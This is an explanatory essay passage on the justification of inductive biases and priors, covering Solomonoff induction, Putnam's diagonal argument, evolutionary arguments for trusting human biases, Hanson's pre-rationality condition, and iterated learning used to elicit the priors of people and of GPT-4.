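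Evidence can wash out a prior only if the competing hypotheses give it different probabilities. The green and grue hypotheses give the same probability to every observation before T, so Bayes' rule doesn't change the ratio between them. If the odds start at 2^100 to 1 in favour of grue, they will be the same at T, whether the jewellers have examined ten emeralds or ten million. The first new emerald after T will show which hypothesis is wrong, but the learner has to predict its colour beforehand. For some questions, the learner can never observe the outcome, such as whether a patient who died would have lived on a different drug.

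Despite these limits, the bound becomes impressive if the pool of rivals is large enough. Suppose the pool contains every computable predictor, meaning every method of prediction that a computer program could carry out. In the long run the learner will then do almost as well, per prediction, as the best method anyone could program. This holds even if nature itself doesn't follow a computable pattern. Sterkenburg compares this result with Hans Reichenbach's hope of vindicating induction by showing that it succeeds whenever any method would.

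### Putnam's diagonal argument and Neth's dilemma

Unfortunately, a learner that combines every computable predictor is not itself computable. The reason goes back to an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published against Carnap in 1963. Putnam thought that a universal inductive method should eventually detect every computable pattern, and that it should be computable itself, since otherwise nobody could use it. He proved that no method can do both. In the simple form that Sterkenburg gives, the argument runs:

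1. Suppose some program gives probabilities for the next bit and eventually learns every computable sequence.
2. Construct a sequence by running the program at each step and then adding whichever bit it considers less likely, or either bit if it considers them equally likely.
3. This sequence is computable, because the instructions for constructing it are themselves a program.
4. The original program never gives a probability above one half to the bit that comes next, so it never learns the sequence.
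5. So there is no such program.

The sequence that defeats a method can be ordinary. In Carnap's family of methods, with two possible symbols and λ set to 2, the probability that the next bit is 0 is the number of 0s so far plus one, divided by the total number of bits so far plus two. At the start both bits have a probability of one half, and we choose 0. The method now gives 0 a probability of 2/3, so we choose 1. The two are level again, and we choose 0. Repeating this produces 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever. Most people would notice the pattern within a few symbols, but the method never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half.

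Solomonoff's universal prior is exempt from the argument only because no program can compute it. Computing M(x) exactly would require knowing whether each program will ever print x, which no general procedure can determine. As a computer runs more programs for longer, its estimate of M(x) rises towards the true value. But a prediction is a ratio of two such estimates, so its error can grow before it shrinks, and there is no general way to tell how close the prediction is to the correct value.

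Anyone who wants a prediction has to stop the calculation at some point. If a computer could follow the rule for when to stop, the whole procedure is computable, and Putnam's construction defeats it. If no computer could follow the rule, it is hard to see how anyone could achieve the ideal.

In 2023 the philosopher Sven Neth argued that defenders of the universal prior can't combine two of their replies to critics. They answer worries about the choice of reference machine by pointing out that universal priors made with different machines come to agree, with probability one, as data accumulate. They answer worries about computability by proposing approximations.

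The theorem about agreement requires the two priors to give probability zero to the same events. Every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, such as the one Putnam would construct against it, and two approximations of the universal prior may exclude different sequences. If they do, they may never agree. Designers could require all acceptable approximations to exclude the same sequences, but that would rule out some computable patterns in advance, and the universal prior was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

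Reviewing the approach in 2026, Sterkenburg concludes that a universal method of prediction is impossible. He also doubts that the approach supports a preference for simplicity. A universal predictor learns every computable pattern because it gives every competing hypothesis some weight, and the proof doesn't depend on giving shorter programs more weight. In Levin's framework, the same priors can also come from biased coin tosses, in which case program length no longer corresponds neatly to probability.

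The advice to approximate the universal prior as closely as possible doesn't help much either, because any computable method counts as an approximation under some choice of reference machine and limit on computing time. An argument for one particular machine would narrow the range of methods, but Sterkenburg remarks that such arguments look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases.

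Sterkenburg makes a similar point about neural networks. Mingard and colleagues (2025) gave networks random weights and recorded which functions from bits to labels they computed. Simpler functions, as measured by a standard compression algorithm, came up far more often. Sterkenburg regards this as an interesting discovery about one bias, but he sees no reason to treat that bias as a stand-in for a universal one. Researchers still have to find out which problems it suits.

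### Justification relative to assumptions

One response is to stop looking for a privileged prior and accept the standard Bayesian view, which leaves the choice of prior open. Its defenders, often called subjective Bayesians, still argue for the rest of the method. They argue that a person whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, and they give similar arguments for revising beliefs by Bayes' rule.

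On this view, someone who assigns high probability to grue hypotheses and reasons coherently from there is not irrational. Many people will find that hard to accept, but the view treats human preferences consistently. A prior is no more justified for being human, and a designer who builds one into a machine is recording an opinion. The designer may have excellent reasons for that opinion, but they will rest on further assumptions that others need not share.

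Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, makes a related distinction between a general learning rule and the inductive bias that a particular application adds to it. Bayes' rule and choosing the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the training data are both general learning rules, and their justifications don't depend on the subject matter. The bias, however, has to come from beliefs about the subject.

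A chemist who has examined one sample of a salt may conclude that every sample will form crystals of the same shape. One sample would normally be very weak evidence, but here it is enough for a confident prediction because the chemist also accepts Haüy's principle that each crystalline substance has a single characteristic form. The support comes from a belief about crystals, not from what people find natural. Similarly, Yann LeCun and colleagues relied on beliefs about images when they chose a convolutional network for reading handwritten digits in 1989.

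Sterkenburg uses this account to answer the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, who argued in 2024 that machine-learning algorithms cannot be free of values even in principle. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Data never settle which generalisation to accept, so every learning algorithm needs further standards, such as simplicity or consistency with accepted theories.
2. Someone has to justify choosing those standards over others.
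3. The justification will depend on social or political values, or the standards will already contain such values.
4. So learning algorithms depend on values.

Johnson uses the example of a sleeping drug to show how a standard can contain values. Regulators approved the drug after trials that ignored differences between men's and women's metabolism. Treating the male body as typical made the analysis simpler, and women took doses that were too high.

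Sterkenburg thinks the argument moves too quickly from the need for assumptions to the need for values. The chemist's assumption is a belief about crystals, adopted to make accurate predictions. If Hume was right that no inductive assumption has an ultimate justification, values can't supply one either. Sterkenburg still accepts much of Johnson's conclusion about actual systems. For instance, LeCun's team had to choose a measure of error and a way of setting the starting weights, and accuracy alone didn't determine either choice.

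His objection also applies to a quick argument for human-like biases, namely that human psychology must settle the choice between hypotheses because the data don't. If the data don't settle it, something else must, but a fact about crystals may be enough.

It is harder to justify Haüy's principle itself, which people accepted after generalising from crystals they had examined and classified by shape. One could define a grue-like notion of "form" on which a cube before T and a hexagonal prism after T have the same form. The same observations would then support a rival principle and a different prediction. If we accept Haüy's principle, the chemist is fully justified, but asking why it is better than its grue-like rival brings back the original problem. Scientists can usually ignore that question because nobody seriously proposes the rival. The reason nobody does may lie in the world, in human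 minds or in both.

### A language suited to human nature

Pruss (2026), in *Algorithmic priors and human nature*, accepts that the choice of language matters and openly bases that choice on human nature. The paper considers priors that come from generating random descriptions in some language. The probability of a situation is the chance that a random description picks it out. "All ravens are black" is a short description, while a list of different colours for different ravens is long. Short descriptions are more likely to be generated, so the prior favours uniform patterns, which is roughly what scientists want.

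Pruss thinks the language would ideally divide the world along its real boundaries. But nobody knows that language, and one of the main aims of science is to discover it. Scientific revolutions, in Thomas Kuhn's sense, often introduce a vocabulary that makes the world easier to describe. If rational people had to start with the right vocabulary, they would already need to know much of what science is trying to discover.

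Yet not every language gives a reasonable prior. Pruss imagines one in which only fairies have short descriptions, so its speakers start out almost certain that fairies exist. He proposes instead using a language that fits humans' nature as communicators. Since the language determines only the prior, people can still learn from evidence and adopt a better vocabulary later.

He then asks why a human-centred choice should lead to truth, and offers two answers. The first is that human nature may require people to place some trust in human nature. The second is that this trust is vindicated if a good God who loves the truth created us. The first answer may explain why people can't reason without relying on their own faculties, but it doesn't explain why those faculties would be accurate. It also gives no direct guidance about a machine, which has no human nature to trust. The second would explain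 why human categories fit the facts, but only for those who accept its premise, so others need a different explanation.

In 2018, contributors to an online forum discussed a more extreme version of the idea, in which the reference machine is a human brain. A person alone in a room with an endless notebook reads instructions in English and writes out the observations they describe. Given enough time, the person can follow any computer program step by step, so the arrangement counts as a universal machine. If a barn burns down and somebody suggests that the old woman next door did it by magic, the explanation "She is a witch" takes only 14 characters, or 112 bits in a common encoding, which makes it one of the simplest available to this machine. In an ordinary programming language, a program that included a human-like agent with magical powers would be enormously longer.

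Enough evidence can overcome a prior that favors the witch hypothesis. A hypothesis has to reproduce the observations in detail, and "she is a witch" doesn't predict which barns will burn or when. Suppose it starts with a 1,000-bit advantage over a theory about lightning and dry hay, but needs ten more bits to describe each fire. The two are level after 100 fires, and the lightning theory is 1,000 bits ahead after 200. After only one fire, the witch hypothesis still leads by 990 bits, and the villagers may act on it.

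A brain is also a strange starting point for a prior because it has already learned a great deal. Some things can be described briefly to a person because that person, or earlier speakers of the language, had evidence about them. A learner that bases its prior on the length of those descriptions and then updates on the same evidence counts that evidence twice.

Pruss proposes a language rather than a whole brain, which reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. English vocabulary also reflects what earlier speakers believed and cared about. A commenter on the forum post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, which asks whether complexity is objective, observed that English is biased towards explanations that involve minds. The commenter thought that Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, favour worlds that change in discrete steps, and that some other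 language would favour continuous mathematics.

A prior based on English would probably favour "emeralds are green" over "emeralds are grue", since English has a short word for green and none for grue. But it would also make witches too likely as an explanation for fires, since "witch" is a short word too. To keep the prior for emeralds and correct it for witches, we would need a reason to think that human categories are more reliable for the colours of stones than for the causes of fires.

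## Does the evolutionary origin of human biases support them or undermine them?

Evolution could explain why human categories are more reliable for some subjects than for others. If people who generalised badly about poisonous plants left fewer descendants, the way people generalise today should reflect some facts about plants. Villagers who blamed a fire on a witch would seldom have left fewer descendants as a result. But natural selection favours whatever helps creatures survive and reproduce, and accuracy only sometimes does, so the evolutionary origin of a human bias could also be a reason to distrust it.

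### An instinct for good guesses

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wondered how scientists find correct hypotheses. A surprising observation has trillions of possible explanations. If only one in a trillion were right, a laboratory that tested one at random every day for a century would test about 36,500 and have about a one in 27 million chance of finding a right one. Yet physicists often come close after a few guesses. Peirce concluded that people have a natural tendency to guess well, and compared it to a chick's ability to peck at food without being taught.

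In his 1903 Harvard lectures, Charles Peirce said that the human instinct for guessing explanations is wrong more often than right, but not overwhelmingly so. He also connected this instinct with particular needs, since getting food requires some feel for physical forces and finding a mate requires some understanding of what others want.

Peirce's evidence is weaker than it looks, because we mostly remember the scientists who guessed well. Physicians wrongly attributed illness to an imbalance of four bodily fluids for well over a thousand years. Successful physicists also start from earlier theories, so their short lists of candidate explanations depend heavily on education.

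Quine offered a mechanism in his essay "Natural Kinds" (1969). A child can't learn the word "yellow" from examples without already finding some things more alike than others, so some standard of similarity must be innate. Quine asked why this standard should match the groupings that matter in nature. His answer was that creatures who keep making bad inductions "have a pathetic but praise-worthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind". The argument runs:

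1. Creatures partly inherit their standards of similarity.
2. Creatures whose standards lead to bad predictions tend to leave fewer offspring.
3. So the standards that living creatures have inherited tend to lead to good predictions.

The conclusion covers only predictions that affected how many offspring a creature left. Quine illustrated this limit with colour, which strongly affects human judgments of similarity and helps people find ripe fruit, but matters little in physics. He thought scientists gradually replace the innate standard of similarity with better ones, as they did when they stopped grouping whales with fish.

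In *Inductive Inference and Its Natural Ground* (1993), the philosopher Hilary Kornblith argued that human inductive biases match the structure of the world. On his account, the world contains natural kinds, which are clusters of properties that occur together because an underlying mechanism keeps them together, and human minds expect such clusters. He drew on experiments in which the psychologists Susan Gelman and Ellen Markman told four-year-olds that a tropical fish breathes underwater and that a dolphin comes up for air. They then showed the children a shark, which looked more like the dolphin, and called it a fish. The children usually said that the shark breathes underwater.

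Kornblith used this match to defend drawing confident conclusions from very few cases, a habit that statisticians often criticise. Someone who has watched one spider of a certain species spin a web can safely expect other members of that species to do the same. The chemist who generalised from a single sample of a salt relied on an explicit principle about crystals, but a child seems ready to reason this way without one. The habit works badly for groups that no common mechanism holds together, so a traveller who meets one rude person from a town learns very little about the other people there.

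The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues study how well simple rules of thumb suit particular environments, and they call a good match "ecological rationality". One of these rules, take-the-best, compares two things by the most reliable cue that distinguishes them and ignores the rest. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person might first check whether one is a capital, and consider other cues only if that doesn't settle it. In a study published in 1999, Gigerenzer's group used 20 real data sets to compare the rule with multiple regression, a standard method that weighs all the cues together. Regression fitted the original data better, but on new cases take-the-best was right 71 per cent of the time and regression 68 per cent.

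A strong bias can therefore help when data are scarce, because it keeps the learner from fitting chance patterns in the sample. But take-the-best, the rule that people may use, isn't necessarily the best one available. Paula Parpart and colleagues showed in 2018 that it is equivalent to Bayesian inference with an infinitely strong prior. Models with a weaker version of the same prior did better in all their simulations.

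### How far the support extends

Natural selection could shape human biases only through the situations our ancestors met. *Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) compares evolution to the training of a large neural network. Both processes adjust many settings until the results are good, without needing to discover the rules behind those results. Such a process can give excellent answers for new cases that fall between familiar ones, but it may fail badly outside the range it has sampled.

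Hasson and colleagues' main example is a face-recognition network that scored between 95 and 99 per cent on common tests after training on 200 million images of 8 million people. They point out that the same network would be worse at recognising East Asian faces if its training set contained only Western ones.

By analogy, we should expect human biases to work best for medium-sized objects, plants, animals and other people, at the speeds and distances that mattered to foragers. Even there, we should expect them to work well only on questions that affected survival. Our ancestors saw the stars every night, but a false belief about what stars are made of would not have made them less likely to survive.

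Yet people have made progress on questions far outside this range. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Wei Dai (2010) asks why humans can do philosophy at all, since it would have given foragers no obvious advantage. He suggests three explanations: that almost every kind of mind has the ability, that it was a side effect of selection for something else, or that humans were lucky. He doesn't know how to tell which is right. If a bias works in philosophy or particle physics, our reason for trusting it there must come mainly from its results in those fields, because selection never acted on how well it performed in them.

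Human biases also come from schooling and culture. An adult's preference for the exactly-one rule over the odd-number rule may come more from arithmetic lessons than from evolution. If so, the evolutionary argument doesn't support it.

### Does fitness beat truth?

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues reject even the limited version of this argument, claiming that selection tends to eliminate accurate perception. *Natural selection and veridical perceptions* (Mark, Marion and Hoffman, 2010) models animals competing for three territories, each with between 1 and 100 units of food. A "truth" animal sees the exact quantities, while a "simple" animal sees green if the quantity is above a threshold and red otherwise. Processing each bit of information uses energy, and the truth animal needs about 20 bits while the simple one needs three.

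With the best threshold, about 58, a simple animal that chooses first gets about 70 units of food on average. With exact perception it would get 75.5, so the extra 17 bits are not worth having if each uses up more than about a third of a unit. Mark and colleagues also have the simple animal choose first, because it sees less, and in most of the conditions they examined for this game, simple animals drove truth animals to extinction.

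That result shows that detailed perception can use more resources than it is worth, but the simple animal's perceptions are still accurate, if coarse, because every green territory has more food than every red one. The more radical result concerns things an animal can have too much of, such as salt. An animal might do best by seeing "too little" and "too much" as the same colour.

In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Martínez reconstructs this case with four signals and a payoff that peaks in the middle of the scale. The best scheme that keeps quantities in order earns an average payoff of 0.48, and the best scheme without that restriction earns 0.67. Hoffman calls the unrestricted kind an "interface", comparing it to the icons on a computer screen, which help people use the machine without resembling its circuits.

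Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, turn the claim into a theorem. Their opening example has three foods and two smells:

| Food | Prior probability | Chance of smell 1 | Chance of smell 2 | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| B | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| C | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

An animal must choose between a food with smell 1 and a food with smell 2. An animal using the "truth" strategy identifies the most probable food for each smell, which is B for smell 1 and C for smell 2. Since B is better than C, it chooses smell 1. An animal using the "fitness-only" strategy calculates the average benefit of each smell. Given smell 1, the probabilities of A, B and C are 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13, and the average benefit is 5. Given smell 2, they are 3/15, 3/15 and 9/15, and the average is 6.6. The fitness-only animal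 chooses smell 2 and does better, because it accounts for the chance of finding the rare but very nutritious food A.

But both strategies start from the same accurate probabilities. The truth strategy loses because it considers only the most probable food when it chooses, while the fitness-only strategy uses all of the probabilities. If a fitness-only animal wrongly believed that food A didn't exist, and that B and C were equally common, it would expect 3.75 from smell 1 and 3.25 from smell 2. It would therefore choose smell 1 and get 5 on average instead of 6.6, so selection favours an accurate prior in this example.

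According to the theorem, the fitness-only strategy strictly dominates the truth strategy with a probability of at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), where n is the number of sensory states. This lower bound is about 78 per cent for ten states and 98 per cent for a hundred. The probability is taken over all possible payoffs and priors, and the proof assumes no particular relation between the two. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's objection to the no-free-lunch theorem applies here too, since nobody has shown that actual environments resemble a random draw from all possible ones.

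Real animals also have several goals. In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) imagine a frog that lays its eggs in moderately salty water but finds its best food in fresh water. If its eyes and skin registered only "good for eggs" and "bad for eggs", it couldn't tell fresh pools from very salty ones when it was hungry. In the researchers' simulations, the difference between the fittest perceptual systems and accurate ones disappeared as the number of independent goals increased. The result depends on perception staying the same when goals change. Berke and colleagues argue that human perception is mostly like this, since a stick doesn't look different when someone stops wanting firewood and starts wanting a weapon.

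Martínez reaches a similar conclusion for an animal that has a single goal but must combine several sources of information. If the best response to a signal depends on context the eye can't detect, the animal does best when its eye passes on accurate information and a later stage of processing selects the response. Hoffman's result holds for creatures that act on one cue without using memory or another sense, and humans are not much like that.

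Another dispute is whether the animals in these games perceive anything truly. One critic suggested that they perceive payoffs accurately. Hoffman's side replied on Leiter Reports (2019) that payoffs are not objective features of the world, because they would disappear if the organism did. Whichever side is right, an animal that expects a food to nourish it has made a prediction that can be right or wrong. But the reply raises a problem with copying human biases into a machine. The machine will not eat the food, so a bias tuned to human payoffs may be wrong for it.

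Evolution can favour a false belief when one kind of error does more harm than another. Suppose jumping away from a rustle in the grass uses one unit of energy, and failing to jump from a snake does as much harm as losing 100. Jumping is then worthwhile whenever the probability of a snake is above 1 per cent. Someone who jumped at every 2-per-cent rustle would be acting sensibly, but if evolution had produced this behaviour by making people believe that a snake was there, the belief would be false 98 times out of 100. A machine that counts snakes for a wildlife survey should not inherit this bias, because it would count snakes that weren't there.

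### Beliefs with accidental causes

A bias can also seem suspect simply because people might easily have had a different one. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that he accepted the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, as philosophers who studied at Oxford in his day generally did. Those who went to Harvard, where Quine taught, generally rejected it. Cohen thought he would probably have rejected it too if he had gone to Harvard, and this bothered him.

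In 2010 Roger White questioned whether discovering the origin of a belief undermines it by itself. If Cohen's arguments for the analytic-synthetic distinction are good, they don't get worse because he heard them in Oxford. If the trouble is that equally capable people at Harvard disagree, he should worry about the disagreement rather than about where he studied. On White's view, the cause of a belief matters only when it is evidence about whether the belief is true.

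Katia Vavova (2018) holds that we must revise a belief when we have good independent reason to think it mistaken, but need not give one up just because we lack independent reason to think it correct. Nobody could give independent reason to trust induction as a whole, because a person who set aside every inductive bias would have no way to show that any of them was reliable. On her principle, people need not abandon their expectations merely on learning that evolution shaped them, but they must revise an expectation when they learn that it keeps proving wrong, as gamblers' expectation of tails after a run of heads does.

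Miriam Schoenfield (2014) offers more protection. She argues that the same evidence sometimes permits more than one reasonable response, depending on a person's standards. Someone with reasonable standards can then keep a belief even if a different upbringing would have given her other standards and another belief. On this view, one person could go on expecting the alarm to follow the exactly-one rule, and someone with a different upbringing could go on expecting the odd-number rule. But an engineer who has to build one of these expectations into a machine needs a reason to choose between them, and permission to keep either doesn't provide one.

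### Hanson's pre-rationality condition

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that people who know where their priors came from have much less freedom than this. In later remarks on Overcoming Bias' *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, he says that if you learned someone had put a probe into your brain a few minutes ago and randomly changed your prior, you would probably want to reverse the change. He asks how a genetic lottery differs from the probe.

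Standard Bayesian models can't express the question, because they assume that everyone already knows everyone's prior. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, adds an imaginary earlier stage, at which a "pre-agent" doesn't yet know which priors people will receive. The pre-agent's beliefs form a pre-prior, which gives a probability to every combination of facts about the world and priors that people might have. Hanson then requires that

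qᵢ(E | p₁, …, p_N) = pᵢ(E).

Here qᵢ is the pre-prior of person i, p₁ to p_N are the priors that the N people receive, and E is any event. Person i's prior must give E the same probability that the pre-agent would give it after learning which priors everyone received. A person must therefore be able to treat having a certain prior as evidence, and to arrive at that same prior by updating on that evidence.

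Hanson applies this condition to two astronomers with the same data, one inclined to think the universe is finite and the other that it is infinite. If one of them thinks nature was equally likely to have swapped their priors, whatever the size of the universe, the condition implies that their priors must agree about its size. To keep a different prior, each astronomer must believe that his own came from a process that tracked the size of the universe, and that his colleague's prior adds no information about it. Ordinary genetic inheritance gives neither of them a reason to believe this.

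A smaller example shows how the condition applies to an evolved bias. Let G be the hypothesis that mushrooms that look alike are usually alike in being poisonous or safe. Suppose nature gives people either a trusting prior, which assigns G a probability of 0.8, or a suspicious prior, which assigns it 0.2. The pre-agent starts by giving G a probability of 0.5. What it should believe after learning that a person received the trusting prior depends on how nature assigns them:

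| Process | Chance of a trusting prior if G is true | Chance of a trusting prior if G is false | Probability of G, given a trusting prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weak selection | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Strong selection | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. Under strong selection, it is (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. This equals the probability that the trusting prior assigns to G, so a trusting person satisfies Hanson's condition. Under weak selection, receiving the trusting prior is some evidence for G, but it only supports a probability of 0.6, so the person has inherited too much confidence. If a coin toss determined which prior the person received, the prior is no evidence for G and the person should return to 0.5.

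G could instead be the hypothesis that an electron always has a definite position. Many people find this obvious, but our ancestors would have survived equally well whether it was true or false. Evolution was therefore no more likely to give us this intuition if it was true than if it was false, so the strength of the intuition should not count as evidence.

The calculation depends on a starting probability of 0.5, and the condition doesn't specify where that number comes from. If the pre-agent had started at 0.9, strong selection would have raised the probability of G to about 0.97, and even the trusting prior would have given G too low a probability. The estimates of how selection works also come from biology, which people learned long after they acquired their priors. Hanson allows for this by letting both sides of the equation depend on background information. But the pre-prior is still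 a prior, so its origin can be questioned too.

He mostly uses the condition to argue against differences between people. Siblings get their genes by a random process that treats them alike, so a woman shouldn't be more optimistic than her brother merely because of her genes. He writes that relying on the average attitude of the species may not violate the condition, but this only permits relying on the average and doesn't justify it. If humans had evolved in a harsher place, they might have been more pessimistic, so their average level of optimism is at best evidence about the place where they did evolve.

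*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* discusses an objection from Wei Dai. In it, a programmer tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that other coins land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. The robot breaks no law of probability, and it correctly believes that the programmer's coin has nothing to do with the others. It still violates Hanson's condition, which doesn't specify how to repair its beliefs. Hanson replied that he was proposing one constraint on rational belief, and that a complete method for becoming rational is too much to ask.

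The post accepts Hanson's view that something is wrong with the robot, but questions how a rule about pre-priors could bind an ordinary reasoner, who has none. The best argument for the condition may be practical, since anyone who can see that a coin toss set the robot's prior would be foolish to bet on its advice.

### Can human biases vouch for themselves?

The arguments for and against human biases both rely on evolutionary theory. People reached that theory by using human inductive biases to generalise from fossils, animal breeding and the distribution of species.

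This problem is especially awkward for Hoffman. In Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014), he writes that the basic terms of scientific observation, including space, time and physical objects, are adaptations of our species and give no insight into reality. But biologists used those terms to describe the organisms and resources that the theory of evolution is about. In *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*, a commentary published by the Psychonomic Society, the psychologist John Hummel objects that if Hoffman's theory is right, we will never know it.

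Hoffman's side replied, in the Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, that no amount of data can prove any scientific theory. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection that this theory, unlike most, casts doubt on its own evidence. If observations don't describe the world, it is hard to see why the observations used to support the theory should count.

The argument for human biases is circular in a less damaging way. Quine said he was unmoved by the objection that Darwin's conclusions are themselves inductive and so can't be used to defend induction, since he had already given up hope of a foundation outside science. But Goodman's riddle limits what the argument can prove. Selection can't have favoured our expectations about mushrooms over grue-like ones that reverse at midnight tonight, which would have worked equally well so far, so we need a further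 inductive step to expect ours to keep working tomorrow.

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of circular argument. A premise-circular argument includes its conclusion among its premises, as when someone argues that a book is reliable because the book says so and everything in it is true. A rule-circular argument has independent premises but uses the rule it is meant to defend:

1. Inductive reasoning has mostly succeeded in the past.
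2. So, by inductive reasoning, it will mostly succeed in the future.

The premise doesn't mention the future, and someone could accept it while rejecting the conclusion. People who already reason inductively can therefore use the argument to learn something about their own method, but not to persuade anyone who doesn't reason that way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, defends this kind of reasoning in his essay "Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom" (2008). He argues that a person who asks whether to trust her own brain can only use that brain to answer. She should examine it using everything she knows, including what she knows about evolution, and change whatever looks faulty. This may be circular, but refusing to think about the question wouldn't give her a better answer. A comment on *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* contrasts this view with Hanson's. For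 Yudkowsky, finding some bias in the process that created a prior isn't enough reason to give up the prior, since no chain of justification is entirely free of bias.

The standard reply imagines a counter-inductivist, who expects past patterns to reverse. She can argue in the same form:

1. Counter-inductive reasoning has mostly failed in the past.
2. So, by counter-inductive reasoning, it will mostly succeed in the future.

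Yudkowsky describes creatures that expect what has failed in the past to work in the future. When somebody asks why they keep using a method that has never worked, they answer that it has never worked before. Their argument is as good in form as our argument that we should trust induction because it has worked before.

Some philosophers, including James Van Cleve in 1984, respond that a rule-circular argument can justify its conclusion if the rule is reliable, even if nobody can prove that it is. If induction is the reliable rule, this would justify induction but not counter-induction. But a counter-inductivist can claim that counter-induction is the reliable one, and the response gives neither side a way to find out who is right.

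Induction's own rule supports using it only while it succeeds, and would count a long run of failures against it, whereas counter-induction's rule supports using it only while it fails. This difference favours induction only for someone who already cares about past success, so it won't persuade a counter-inductivist. But engineers do care about past success, and the self-examination that Yudkowsky recommends has produced results they can use. For example, psychologists used ordinary human induction to discover the gambler's error, which is a human bias that engineers can avoid copying.

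### What an engineer can take from evolution

An engineer who already trusts ordinary science can set aside the counter-inductivist and ask whether natural selection tested a particular bias on problems like hers. Suppose she is building a robot to tidy kitchens, which has to predict which objects will roll, spill or break. People's ancestors handled solid objects and liquids every day, so she has reason to think a human-like bias is more likely to be reliable than an arbitrary alternative, and she can reasonably start with it.

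If her next project is to predict which molecules will bind to a protein, she has no such reason. A bias that chemists find natural may still be good, but its support would come from what chemists have learned. Human intuitions about molecules are in the same position as those about electrons.

Even for the kitchen robot, the engineer should separate what people expect from how they react to it. A person may treat every dark shape on the floor as a possible snake or spider because missing a real one was once fatal. The engineer can give the robot the same categories but decide herself how heavily to penalize each kind of error. She can also choose the strength of the bias, as Parpart's group did when they weakened the prior behind take-the-best.

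An engineer may not need evolutionary support for a bias for long. Hasson and colleagues note that a person knows roughly 5,000 faces, while the face-recognition network trained on 8 million. With that many examples from the environment where a system will work, an engineer can test a bias directly, and its evolutionary origin will add little to the results. Evolutionary support is most useful when examples are few. For example, a robot in its first hour in a new house has to decide how to pick up a jug it has never seen, and human expectations about jugs rest on far more experience than the robot has.

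## Do machines given human biases learn better?

To test whether human expectations would help a robot with an unfamiliar jug, researchers can build those expectations into machines and measure how well the machines learn. But they first have to find out what people expect, which is difficult because people's answers about new cases reflect both their prior expectations and evidence they have recently seen.

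### Measuring a prior with iterated learning

In iterated learning, each learner's answers become the next learner's data. One person studies some examples and then answers questions about new cases. A second person studies those answers as if they were facts, and her answers go to a third. The original examples gradually lose their influence, and the answers come to reflect the learners' shared preferences.

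If the learners follow Bayes' rule, we can calculate where this process ends. Suppose they all have the same prior, p(h), over hypotheses h. Each learner sees data d from the previous one and chooses a hypothesis at random according to its posterior probability, p(h | d), which is its probability in the light of the data. She then uses that hypothesis to produce data for the next learner. If one learner's hypothesis follows the prior, the next learner's does too:

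Σ_h p(d | h) p(h) = p(d)

Σ_d p(h | d) p(d) = p(h).

The first line gives the probability that the next learner sees data d. The second averages her choice of hypothesis over all the data she might see, which gives the prior again. Under fairly general conditions, the chain also converges to the prior from any starting point, if learners can get from any hypothesis to any other.

In an invented example based on the alarm, people consider only two rules, giving the exactly-one rule a probability of 70 per cent and the odd-number rule 30 per cent. Each learner sees the previous learner's prediction for one of the eight lamp panels, chosen at random. The two rules disagree only when all three lamps are lit, so seven times out of eight the learner gets no evidence about which rule the previous learner used and chooses according to her prior. If the first teacher believes the odd-number rule,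 the chance that the next learner chooses the exactly-one rule is about 61 per cent. For the learner after her it is 69 per cent, and for later learners it stays very close to 70.

In 2007 the psychologists Michael Kalish, Thomas Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky arranged 288 students in 32 chains of nine, in which each student after the first learned from the previous student's answers. The students saw horizontal bars of different widths and learned to predict the height of a matching vertical bar. The first student in each chain learned from heights that rose with width, fell with width, followed a U-shaped curve or were random. By the end, 28 chains had settled on a rising straight line, three had settled on a falling line and one hadn't settled. Earlier experiments had suggested that people find rising straight lines easiest to learn, so the method recovered a bias that psychologists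 already had reason to expect.

This result is also a reason for caution about long-lived beliefs, because the starting data make no difference to the outcome of a long chain. If people learn a belief only from earlier people's answers, its survival for many generations may be evidence only about human minds, not about the subject of the belief.

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied the method to GPT-4. In one task, they told the model a man's current age and asked it to predict how long he would live. They then picked a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and asked again. Each chain of questions ran for 12 rounds, and they ran 100 chains for each task. The priors they recovered, for quantities such as lifespans, film revenues and the strength of causes, looked much like those that psychologists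 had recovered from people. For causes and coin tosses, the only human results they had were published graphs, so they compared the model's priors with people's by eye.

The calculation assumes that learners choose hypotheses at random in proportion to their posterior probabilities. If everyone in the alarm example picked the more probable rule instead, every chain would end at the exactly-one rule, and an observer would wrongly infer a prior of 100 per cent. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) applies this distinction to one of Zhu and Griffiths' tasks. In that task, GPT-4 received the results of ten coin tosses and estimated the coin's chance of heads, and the estimate determined the next ten tosses. Most chains ended near 0 or 1, which seemed to show that the model's prior for this task, like people's, favours heavily biased coins.

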